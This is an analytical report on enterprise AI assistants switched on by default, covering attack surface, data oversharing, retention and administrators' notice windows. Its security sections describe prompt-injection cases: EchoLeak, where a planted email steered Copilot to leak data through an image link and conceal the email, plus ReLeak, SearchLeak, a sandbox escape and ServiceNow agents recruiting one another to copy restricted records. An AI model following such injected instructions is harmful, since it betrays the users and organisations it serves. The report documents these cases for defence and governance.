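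If an administrator still has not answered, the supplier has to decide which mistake would be worse. If the feature starts too late, staff lose some time, but only until someone turns it on. If it starts too early, it may expose a confidential document or break a promise to a client, and switching it off afterwards will not undo that. For a new model from a company the customer has already approved, inside an assistant it already uses, both harms are usually small and the case for waiting is weak. The case is much stronger for a feature that gains access to mailboxes, involves another company or acts on a user's behalf. Microsoft's treatment of macros suggests a compromise, in which the supplier leaves the basic chat assistant on and keeps those riskier features off until the customer agrees to them.

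## Does a default-on assistant give attackers more to attack?

An assistant that sees only what its user types gives an outsider little to attack. An outsider can steal data through an assistant that reads text the outsider wrote, can reach private data, and can send information out or act on other systems. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or take something out, and an assistant with all three abilities provides both kinds.

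Company mailboxes have held strangers' emails alongside private ones for decades. That was less of a problem when the email program only displayed a message and the reader decided what to do about it. An assistant vulnerable to prompt injection may instead follow instructions in the message. Adir Gruss, co-founder of the security company Aim Security, called the mixing of trusted and untrusted data the basic design flaw of AI agents and compared such an agent to a person who does everything he reads (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

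### Which conditions a default can switch on

Installing the Copilot app on a computer does not by itself meet any of the three conditions. A chat assistant without grounding may read untrusted text when it searches the web or the user pastes some in, but it cannot search the company's files. Grounding in a mailbox meets two conditions, because the mailbox holds both confidential correspondence and messages from anyone who knows the address. Microsoft's default for Work IQ, which links Copilot to company data, is therefore a much bigger security decision than its default for the chat window.

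The ways data can get out are easier to overlook. An assistant that shows images, saves files or runs code can send data elsewhere in the process, even if nobody designed the feature to do that. Agents can also change records or send messages. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that an agent can take only authorised steps and still produce a result that nobody approved.

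Defaults can build up in the same way. An administrator might approve an assistant that only writes text, and the supplier might later add file creation, switched on by default. The update would look minor in the release notes, yet it could supply the missing condition. Replacing the language model adds none of the three conditions, although the new model may be easier or harder to mislead than the old one.

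### EchoLeak

Aim Security's researchers spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot functioned internally. In January 2025 they found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email, an attack they named EchoLeak. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The researchers' own report, Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), and an academic case study, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), describe the same sequence of events.

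The attacker's email looked like ordinary business. Its instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot fetched the email during grounding, along with the employee's own material, if the email seemed relevant. The researchers had written it to seem relevant to many everyday topics. The model then followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information it had been given into a web address in its answer. The employee's app loaded that address automatically, through a Microsoft service that Copilot's safeguards allowed, and this sent the information to the attacker's server. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

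Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim did have to use Copilot, however, so an employee who had a licence but never used it was not exposed to EchoLeak. In both technical accounts, Copilot retrieves the malicious email in response to a question, and Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who will "at least occasionally invoke Copilot". Goldman's article differs, describing Copilot as scanning emails in the background.

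Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month. Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the very high side, and that the repair took that long partly because the problem was so new that the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about it first. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, and the researchers knew of none. Customers could hardly have confirmed this themselves, because their employees would have seen so little of an attack, so they have to rely largely on Microsoft's word. The only known attack was the researchers' own demonstration, so EchoLeak was a "real-world" exploit, as Reddy and Gujral call it, only in the sense that it worked on a real product.

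The finders have given two accounts of the role of default settings. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says that Copilot's default configuration put most organisations at risk and that customers could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* repeated the point about defaults. But Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Ravia's account fits better with the fact that Microsoft did not begin previewing a DLP control for external email until June 2026. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added some options of this kind, which may partly explain the conflicting accounts.

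EchoLeak exploited Copilot's default of treating emails from strangers as sources for its answers. Copilot itself was not switched on by default in early 2025. Organisations had to buy licences first, and could have avoided the attack by not giving anyone Copilot.

### Further attacks on Copilot in 2026

Researchers kept finding new routes after Microsoft closed that one. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that could steal emails, meeting details, private files and one-time sign-in codes. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it. In August, Lahav's *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) showed that a malicious document could let an attacker hold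 a continuing conversation with someone else's Copilot.

On 3 December the team that discovered EchoLeak, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel, one year on. Each attack begins with an email that takes effect when the user asks Copilot something. The stolen data could then leave through an image in the answer, a document that Copilot saved, or code that Copilot ran (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Microsoft had documented that its sandbox, the sealed-off area where this code runs, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Microsoft has fixed all three flaws, and Cato knows of no attacker who used them.

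Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial reason to be pessimistic. But Microsoft's prompt-injection protections stopped none of the three attacks, and each attack got data out through a useful ability that Copilot had gained. Adding such abilities to a data-connected assistant probably also enlarges its attack surface, even when customers see only a better version of a product they already have.

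These demonstrations show that the attacks could work, but not how often an attempt would succeed against an ordinary organisation, where the email has to get past spam filters and then match a question that somebody happens to ask. A severity score doesn't tell us this either, because it rates how bad a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

### ServiceNow's default settings

Microsoft treated EchoLeak and ReLeak as flaws and fixed them. ServiceNow, whose software companies use to run IT help desks and other internal services, responded differently when a researcher showed that its AI agents could turn against a customer. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an agent with a harmless job could enlist a more powerful one. He told The Hacker News (2025) that this is the expected result of certain default options and "isn't a bug in the AI".

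Three defaults made the attack possible, according to Costello's report for AppOmni. The language models that ServiceNow offered for its agents supported "agent discovery", which lets one agent look for another that can help with a task. Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team. ServiceNow also marked each published agent as discoverable. Costello thinks many customers never realised their agents had been grouped.

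To test the weakness, Costello created a user who could submit help-desk tickets but could not read other people's. That user submitted a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent read the instructions and called on a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. This worked because ServiceNow's agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user an administrator's role and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all these tests.

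ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Customers who wanted a different setup had to configure it themselves, for instance by separating agents into small teams so that a harmless agent could not reach a powerful one.

The attack worked only if the attacker had an account that could submit tickets, the customer had deployed the agents, and the agents' tools could run without anyone's approval. ServiceNow's setting that forces supervised tools to run autonomously was off by default, which was the safer choice. Costello recommends supervision for any tool that can edit records or send email, and *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) likewise places human approval before consequential or irreversible actions. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, but customers can follow the advice about settings without buying it.

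Of these cases, ServiceNow's is the clearest example of a default creating a weakness. Customers who chose to use agents had not necessarily chosen to let every agent in a channel call all the others. An administrator who tested each agent separately could easily have missed what two of them could do together.

### How much a default adds to exposure

Switching an assistant on by default could enlarge the effect of a flaw like EchoLeak. Exposure can be measured as the number of seats (user accounts) with the assistant enabled, multiplied by the days until the supplier fixes the flaw. Consider a hypothetical company with 10,000 seats that waits 120 days for a fix. If administrators have enabled the assistant for 15% of seats, the exposure is 180,000 seat-days. If the supplier's default has enabled it for 90%, the exposure is 1,080,000 seat-days, six times as much.

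The figure of 120 days is realistic. Faisal's dates for ReLeak imply that Microsoft took between 28 and 50 days after Cato's report to fix the code-running flaw, and between 83 and 109 days to fix each of the others. EchoLeak took longer to fix. The period of exposure is longer than the repair time, because a flaw exists before a researcher reports it.

The sixfold difference is probably too large, because these attacks work only on people who use the assistant. In the randomised Copilot experiment, most licence holders did not use it in a given week. The ratio would stay at six if the unused share were the same in both versions of the company, but people who asked for an assistant are likely to use it more than people who simply found it there. Suppose 60% of seats are in use when administrators choose who gets the assistant, and 20% when it is on by default. The default then only doubles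 the exposure.

Any reduction in shadow AI use should also be subtracted. If the default led 1,000 more employees to give up an unapproved chatbot for the whole 120 days, it would remove 120,000 seat-days of a different kind of exposure.

| Illustrative company with 10,000 seats | Administrators enable 15% | Default enables 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Enabled seats | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| Seat-days over 120 days | 180,000 | 1,080,000 |
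| Assumed share of enabled seats in use | 60% | 20% |
| Seat-days in use | 108,000 | 216,000 |
| After subtracting displaced shadow AI | 108,000 | 96,000 |

On these assumptions, the default is slightly safer. That result depends on treating a day with an unapproved chatbot and a day with an assistant that can search the mailbox as equally risky. If the chatbot holds only what employees paste into it and a day of using it carries a quarter of the risk, the default's total is 186,000, which is clearly worse. Here the default is safer only if the chatbot is at least 90% as risky as the assistant. There is also no good evidence that defaults displace shadow AI on anything like this scale.

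The correction for unused seats may be too large. A malicious email can sit in a mailbox for weeks, so someone who asks Copilot one question a month may still trigger the attack. Only people who never use the assistant while the flaw is exploitable should be left out of the count entirely. In the Copilot experiment, only a small minority never opened the assistant. For the imaginary company, the default probably multiplies exposure by between two and six, before allowing for shadow AI.

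Seat-days measure how much opportunity an attacker has, but a single success may be enough. If each enabled seat independently has a probability *p* of leaking data before the fix, the chance of at least one leak among *n* seats is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 100,000, that chance is about 1.5% for 1,500 seats and 8.6% for 9,000. With *p* at one in 1,000, it is 78% for 1,500 seats and nearly 100% for 9,000. A restrictive default therefore does most to prevent a first leak when attacks rarely succeed, and mainly reduces the number of leaks when they often do.

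One finance director's account may hold more worth stealing than a hundred trainees' accounts. A company that enables the assistant for senior staff first could therefore expose much of its most sensitive data to attackers through only a few accounts.

### Whether central patching is enough

Suppliers can reply that they fix cloud services themselves, for every customer at once, which is an advantage over older software. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and ReLeak on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install, whereas the owners of servers infected by Code Red had to install a patch. A small organisation with no security staff got Microsoft's fixes at the same time as a bank. For a known bug with a working fix, central patching probably protects most customers better than relying on them to install it.

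Customers learned about ReLeak 18 days after the last repair and about EchoLeak the month after Microsoft had finished fixing it. Waiting was sensible, because publishing sooner would have helped attackers, but it meant that administrators could not have switched the assistant off in response to either flaw while it was open. Exposure depended instead on the earlier decision about who should have the assistant at all. When the assistant is on by default, the supplier makes that decision for any customer who has not acted.

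Central patching fixes particular attack routes, but the underlying weakness has so far remained. Goldman reports Gruss's view that a lasting solution needs either purpose-built controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking all outside content and telling the model never to follow instructions in it. They accept that keeping this content separate can make an assistant less useful, because it may ignore something relevant. Marking also works only if the model treats marked content as it was told to. David C warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, which is a reason to doubt that the model always will.

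Finally, a supplier patches only what it regards as a fault. ServiceNow considered agent discovery a feature, so its customers could have waited indefinitely for a fix. When a risky default works as the supplier intended, customers have to find and change it themselves.

### A control for external email

Microsoft has been developing a DLP rule that would remove one of the conditions for an attack like EchoLeak by preventing Copilot from referring to, summarising or drawing on emails from outside the organisation. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) says the rule will be off by default, so Copilot will continue to use external emails unless an administrator turns the rule on.

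Microsoft first announced the general release for late July 2026. In July it postponed the release to late January 2027, and in November to June 2027. Administrators have been able to try a preview since June 2026.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) reports that the rule worked in a test of the preview. With the rule on, Copilot could not find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The rule also applies to old messages, so employees may get a different answer to a question they have asked before. It treats any address outside the tenant's own domains as external, including those of sister companies that have formally linked their tenants. Microsoft extended the preview, and the article speculates that it did so to measure how well the rule works and smooth out such problems.

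There is a reasonable case for leaving the rule off at first. Much of what people want from an assistant is in emails from customers and suppliers, and Copilot would be far less useful to a sales team without them. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to accounts that attackers are likely to target, such as executives' accounts. That would protect the most valuable mailboxes and let most staff keep the full assistant, but an administrator has to know the rule exists.

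Even for those accounts, the rule covers only email from outside. It would not stop instructions hidden in a shared document, as in Lahav's attack, or in a link, as in SearchLeak. An attacker who had taken over a colleague's account could also send the malicious email from inside the company.

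## What a default-on assistant does to an organisation's control of its data

Microsoft promises that its assistant shows people only what they already have permission to open, and Google promises the same for Gemini in its Workspace privacy guide. If an assistant gives nobody new access, it seems not to need further approval.

Apart from occasional bugs, the promise appears to be true. But permissions control only who can open a file, not how likely anyone is to find it or what the assistant does with its contents.

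### A salary file that nobody had found

Suppose an HR manager at a company with 2,000 staff wants help with a formula in a salary spreadsheet. She saves a copy to a project site so that a colleague in finance can open it, not realising that the whole company has access to the site. He fixes the formula, and they both forget about the copy. It sits among old project files for two years under the name "review_v3_final". Every employee can open it, but nobody has a reason to look there.

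Suppose a company's assistant gains access to SharePoint, and an employee preparing for her annual review asks it what senior engineers at the company usually earn. The assistant searches everything she has permission to read, finds a spreadsheet, and answers with her colleagues' salaries. She was not looking for a confidential file, and the assistant followed the permissions exactly. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a consultant's guide, calls this kind of oversharing the most commonly underestimated risk.

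Somebody could also have found the spreadsheet with an ordinary search box, by typing the right words and opening the right result. The assistant makes discovery much more likely because it reads files and can use their contents to answer a person who had no particular file in mind.

Suppose 2,000 employees have permission to open a file, and without the assistant each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of coming across it in a year. The expected number who find it is 0.1, and the chance that anyone does is about 10%. If the assistant raises each person's chance to 1 in 200, the expected number is 10 and discovery is almost certain. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the expected number of people who find a file can rise a hundredfold with no change in who has permission to open it.

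The company needed to fix its permissions with or without an assistant, because an intruder with any employee's password could have taken the file at any time during those two years. A supplier could fairly say that the real mistake was the HR manager's. But connecting the assistant to company files by default, before an audit, makes it more likely that an employee will find the file through the assistant and learn what her colleagues earn before an administrator can close access.

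Nobody seems to have independently measured how common oversharing is. Software can count the files that are open to everyone, but it cannot determine who needs them, so any rate depends on someone's judgement. Companies that sell tools for finding overshared files also have a reason to report high rates. Practitioners offer only anecdotes, such as Redmond's recollection that AI "had a great time wandering across SharePoint" when Copilot launched. An organisation can get a better estimate of its own oversharing by taking a few hundred files that contain salaries, health details or client information and counting how many are open to the whole company.

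One of Google's defaults restricts Gemini more than the user's own permissions do. When people outside the organisation have access to a document, Gemini's side panel does not draw on the user's other files and emails unless the user changes the search settings. Google set this default because private information could otherwise end up in a document that outsiders can see.

Google also says that Gemini will not retrieve a file for a user whom the organisation has barred from downloading, printing or copying it. This would protect the salary spreadsheet if someone had applied the restriction, but people tend to leave forgotten copies unrestricted.

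### The confidential-email bug

Even careful labelling does not always keep an assistant from processing confidential data. On 21 January 2026, customers reported to Microsoft that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their data loss prevention (DLP) rules were set to prevent this. Microsoft published advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

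Sent messages often include earlier emails, so TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot also had access to what other people had written.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the rule after the fix arrived by sending a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros questions how Microsoft tests its software before release, since confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items and this is easy to check.

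Microsoft's defence was that nobody saw anything they were not already authorised to see. In a statement printed in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said that the user had written the emails and stored them in their own folders, and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact".

The defence is right about access, but the DLP rule was meant to stop Copilot from processing protected content. Suppose a lawyer is allowed to read her own draft advice, but her firm has promised the client that no AI system will process it. If Copilot summarises the draft, the firm has broken its promise even if only she sees the summary. She might also paste the summary into an unlabelled document, where the rule would no longer protect it. Microsoft accepted part of this argument in the same statement, which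 says that Copilot is "designed to exclude protected content" and that its behaviour fell short of this. The policies remained intact in that nobody had changed them, but ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* explains that they did not apply in those two folders.

The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* quotes Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. He argues more broadly that executives think applying a label fulfils their duty of care, when "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Amazon competes with Microsoft, but his criticism also applies to Amazon's own cloud.

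The known harm from this bug is small, and there is no sign that any outsider obtained an email through it. But TechInformed (2026) reports that public copies of the incident notice omitted when Microsoft introduced the bug, how many tenants it affected and how many emails Copilot processed. A firm that had made a promise to a client could not tell from these notices whether it had kept that promise.

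The bug is most worrying for careful customers, because it affected organisations that had written the rule and applied the labels. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros still recommends the rule for every tenant with Copilot, and suggests also using Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. Using both makes sense for SharePoint documents, since one may still work when the other fails, but Restricted Content Discovery does not cover email.

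### How long to keep conversations with an assistant

An assistant also creates new data, including users' questions, its answers and any notes it keeps about each person. A default can determine how long these records last. GitHub, for example, is extending retention in its merged Copilot from 28 days to the life of the account. According to its August notice, this is because Copilot Chat on the website will move to the system that previously ran only the cloud agent, which already keeps data that long.

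Under a 28-day limit, GitHub holds only the last four weeks of a team's conversations. If the team uses the chat at a steady rate, GitHub would hold about 39 times as much three years after the change, and the total would keep growing. Programmers paste error logs into these chats, and the logs may contain customers' details or passwords. Anyone who broke into an account would find years of this material instead of a month's worth. However, a longer history lets programmers return to earlier work, and some organisations need to keep records for audits.

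Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot-Umbau*, advises German readers to include the change in their *Löschkonzept*, the plan for when an organisation deletes each kind of data. An organisation whose plan says 28 days can change the plan or opt out of the merged product. If it opts out, its staff lose Copilot on the GitHub website and in the mobile app. In its notice, GitHub mentions no setting that would keep the chat under the old limit. It tells administrators to look for the new policy under "Copilot cloud agent (coming soon)", which is not an obvious place for a change to chat retention.

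Google lets administrators shorten how long it keeps conversations in the Gemini app without giving up the assistant. They can have conversations deleted automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, or turn conversation history off, in which case Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours. If they don't choose a period, Google's default of 18 months applies.

Microsoft's assistant also keeps a memory of facts about each user. *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026) reports that administrators can now apply retention policies to this memory. The organisation sets how long these policies preserve earlier versions of items that the user has edited or deleted. This helps an employer that must keep records, but an employee who deletes a memory may wrongly assume it is gone.

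A related feature, Enhanced Personalization, now learns from Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails, according to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026). Administrators and users can only turn the whole feature on or off, so an administrator cannot keep the earlier version and refuse the new sources.

### Sorting employees' work into categories

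In November 2026 Microsoft began switching on a feature that classifies the work people do with Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks such as assembling a report from several workbooks, and with other agents in the tenant. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's notice and documentation, explains that the feature sorts activity into a fixed list of uses, such as "project scheduling". A second default-on feature then assigns a cost and an estimated value to each use in Cowork. Microsoft's announcement of the same day, *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), lists "business value analytics" among the improvements.

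The software classifies a person's work by analysing their job title and role, their use of AI tools, and key phrases from their emails, meetings and documents. Microsoft says these signals may change over time. The categories are general. In Microsoft's example, work on a confidential project might appear as "Functional requirements definition", without the project's name.

Microsoft says that managers and administrators get only aggregated results for people's work, and that nobody else can see how the software has classified an individual. It also says that it does not see the underlying content, and that the results are meant to show trends rather than "to audit individual interactions". KBY Technologies sees no reason to doubt these assurances but points out that they are the supplier's own account. Aggregation protects people less in small groups. If only two people in a department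 use Cowork, a summary of its use reveals quite a lot about both.

The feature covers only tenants in Microsoft's Frontier programme that have at least 50 Copilot licences. Cowork itself is off by default, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026). An affected customer has therefore chosen to join the previews and to use Copilot's agents, but neither choice amounts to a decision to analyse employees' emails to work out which uses of AI are worth paying for.

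The feature meets a real business need, because customers pay for Cowork according to use and want to know what they are getting for the money. But that is also a reason to ask the administrator first, since the administrator is the one who wants the information. If asking delayed the feature by a few weeks, the customer would lose little beyond some early statistics.

Microsoft's notice about classifying agents and people's work in Cowork told customers that "no action is required". The notice was dated 17 November and the rollout was planned to begin in mid-November, so some tenants may have had almost no warning. Administrators can turn off the classification of agents for the whole tenant. For people's work in Cowork, they can turn it off completely for chosen groups or leave it off until each person opts in. Employees can also turn it off for themselves in Cowork. Classification then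 stops within about a day, but Microsoft hides the existing results instead of deleting them.

This feature is the clearest example of what the promise about permissions leaves out. The employer gains new information about its staff from emails they wrote for another purpose, even though no employee gains access to a colleague's file.

### SURF's assessment of Copilot

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, examined these risks in 2024 with the consultancy Privacy Company. They carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a structured study of how a system could harm the people whose data it handles. The assessment covered employees and adult students and found four high risks. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reported that SURF advised schools that December not to use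 Copilot for the time being.

Microsoft then negotiated with SURF and with SLM, the Dutch government's office for managing strategic suppliers, and made changes. The revised 217-page assessment of September 2025 found no remaining high risks, two medium ones and nine low ones, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) summarised the result as "amber lights" and reported SURF's advice to exercise restraint.

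One medium risk is that Copilot's answers may contain inaccurate or incomplete personal data. Permissions cannot prevent this, because a false statement about a colleague may not come from any file. The other is that Microsoft keeps usage data for 18 months, with people's names replaced by codes. SURF considered that period excessive.

The nine low risks are low only if each institution takes the recommended measures. These include writing clear AI policies, blocking Copilot's access to Bing and carefully monitoring the quality of work people produce with Copilot. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data. Few of these measures would be in place if an assistant were switched on without warning.

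SURF and SLM reassessed Copilot again in 2026. In May, Kimmijser, who leads Microsoft's public sector business in the Netherlands, gave the company's account in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, saying that the advice was unchanged and the same two medium risks remained. Kimmijser stressed that schools and government bodies could still use Copilot responsibly. In response to the first risk, Microsoft says users must check what Copilot writes. On the second, it says that 18 months is a maximum and that the data does not include customers' content.

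Kimmijser also mentions a filter, developed by Microsoft in discussion with works councils, that helps prevent Copilot from judging employees based on their workplace messages. This is another restriction that Microsoft has added on top of permissions. A manager may be entitled to read every message in a team's channel, but a written verdict on which team member is least committed would be something new. SURF wanted more information about the filter and a way to adjust it, since a filter can also remove content that belongs in an answer.

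The Dutch institutions could wait for Microsoft to reduce Copilot's risks before using it. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) explains that people in higher education could use Copilot only if their institution allowed it, and SURF advised institutions not to allow it. Microsoft reduced all four high risks in the nine months or so between the first assessment and the revised one. If Copilot had been on by default, any institution that had not turned it off would have run it with those risks, and SURF might have had less bargaining power. A small company could not have negotiated changes like these on its own, though it may benefit from them if Microsoft made them for all customers.

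### The work that a new default creates

Each organisation still has plenty to do after a central assessment. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Privacy Impact Assessment*, an update for its Dutch customers, Microsoft describes the Dutch study as support for institutions carrying out their own assessments. The main tasks fall to several groups of people.

| Task | Who usually does it | Why a new default may require it |
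|---|---|---|
| Permission clean-up | IT staff and the owners of each site | The assistant can find files that staff could open but had never come across |
| Labelling | The security team, and everyone who writes documents | A rule that relies on labels misses unlabelled files |
| Impact assessment | The data protection officer or privacy team | The feature uses personal data in a new way |
| Subprocessor records | Lawyers and procurement staff | Another company starts handling the data |
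| Retention | Records managers | Chats and memories need a deletion date |
| Legal discovery | Lawyers | Prompts and answers may be evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers must be able to find and preserve them |
| Staff notices | HR, with the works council if there is one | Employees need to know what the feature reads |

Suppliers help with some of this. Google publishes a guide for customers that must assess Gemini, and Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) gives public bodies a template to adapt. The customer still has to fill it in, which can be a large job. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), the Danish state's assessment of Copilot by Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, is 245 pages long. The agencies finished the first version on 1 December 2025 and the second, with updated contents and appendices, on 23 February 2026.

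Later changes take less time, but there are many of them. When Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, customers with an existing assessment had to add the company to it and redraw their diagram of where data goes. *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026), a consultant's blog post, estimates that this takes half a day to a full day, though that may not hold for a large organisation. At that rate, ten such changes a year would take one to two working weeks, not including time spent checking file permissions.

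Changing a technical setting can require several of these tasks at once. Flex routing, for instance, lets Microsoft process European customers' Copilot requests outside the EU at peak times. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* advises that an organisation that keeps flex routing on may need a new impact assessment and may have to update the policies that tell employees and customers how it handles their data.

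Sometimes a customer cannot finish setting up its data controls because the supplier has not finished building them. Microsoft put Copilot Cowork on general release in June 2026 with audit logs, support for legal discovery and a feature that carries a source document's label over to new documents. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026) reported that support for data loss prevention (DLP) would come later. Because Cowork was off by default, an organisation that depended on DLP could wait for that support before turning it on. If Cowork had been on by default, the organisation would have had to notice the gap and switch it off.

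An organisation that wants the assistant has to do most of these tasks whether the feature is on by default or opt-in. The default mainly affects when they happen, because an organisation that leaves the feature on has to finish them within the notice window or do them with the assistant already running. Fifteen or thirty days may be enough to update a subprocessor list, but probably not to review the permissions on ten years of shared files.

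Suppliers could do more of the work that is the same for every customer. When a new company starts processing their data, thousands of Microsoft's customers each redraw the same data-flow diagram, although Microsoft knows better than they do where the data goes. It could publish the diagram with each announcement, along with the retention period and a draft notice for staff. Only the customer, however, can decide who should be able to open sensitive files such as salary records.

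## Whether administrators can really opt out

An administrator who reads every notice and acts promptly can refuse most of the AI features that Microsoft, GitHub and Google switch on by default. But the refusal may cover less than the administrator expects, and the supplier may not honour it for long. A real opt-out needs a notice that reaches someone able to act on it, enough time to decide, a control that records the decision and covers every route to the feature, and a supplier that respects the choice afterwards. These suppliers usually provide some kind of control. They have done less well at giving administrators enough time and covering every route, and Microsoft has sometimes overridden customers' choices.

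### Whether the notice reaches anyone

Microsoft makes more than 1,400 change announcements a year, according to *Practical Scenarios*, a community-supported guide on its documentation site. That is about 27 a week, most of them in the Message Center. Michael Blumenthal, the guide's principal author, said in ChangePilot's *Microsoft modernising M365 change management*, "You can't even read all of them anymore." At five minutes each, one person would need 117 hours a year, or about three working weeks, to read them.

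Administrators can filter the messages by product, and a well-run IT department should catch any that require action by a certain date. The guide also describes organisations at the other extreme, where nobody is assigned to read the messages and every change comes as a surprise. These organisations formally have an opt-out but can't use it in practice.

Some administrators who do read the notices find them unhelpful. In April 2026 Microsoft introduced a new format. AdminDroid's *Microsoft 365's modernized change management* says it puts the impact, the required action and any compliance considerations at the top. Barber (2026) presented it in *Modernizing Change Management for Microsoft 365 Customers* as the successor to "30-day notification posts for major changes". One administrator, who had followed the Message Center since it began, replied that most messages now seemed to be AI-generated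 and did not explain how a change would affect anyone. Barber answered that Microsoft uses AI to help draft the posts but that a person reviews every one.

A notice can also be accurate for one customer and wrong for another. In April Microsoft told some European customers that flex routing, its use of computers outside the EU at busy times, would be on by default, and told others that it would be off. In the comments on Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026), a reader with a Dutch tenant quoted the "off" version to an author who had seen only the "on" version. According to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* (2026), Microsoft told the Dutch site Tweakers that large companies, schools and public bodies might have flex routing off by default.

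If Microsoft divided its customers that way, small businesses got the default that required them to act, although they are the least likely to have someone reading the Message Center. Large and public organisations may have stricter duties about where their data goes, which could explain the choice. Because the default differs between tenants, an administrator could read a correct article about flex routing and draw the wrong conclusion about their own tenant. Microsoft tells customers with older tenants to check the Message Center for the default that applies to them, but opening the setting is quicker and more reliable.

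### How long customers have to decide

Most of the notice windows in recent cases lasted about four weeks, and two of them lasted about two.

| Change | Announced | Effective or planned date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Copilot, most tenants outside Europe | 8 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 30 |
| Copilot setting in Fabric, Microsoft's data analytics platform | 13 January 2026 | 12 February 2026 | 30 |
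| Flex routing, some EU and EFTA tenants | 3 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 14 |
| Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, EU, EFTA and UK | 3 April 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 31 |
| OpenAI as a subprocessor | 9 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 15 |
| GitHub Copilot models | About 29 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 28 |
| GitHub Copilot features | 24 September 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 28 |

Some of these windows gave administrators less time than they appear to. The first ran across Christmas and New Year, which left about 19 working days in many countries. The OpenAI window had 11 working days, and Microsoft revised the notice's text on 14 July, ten days before the deadline. Valiukas (2026), who dates the flex routing notice to 3 April, points out that it came out around Easter.

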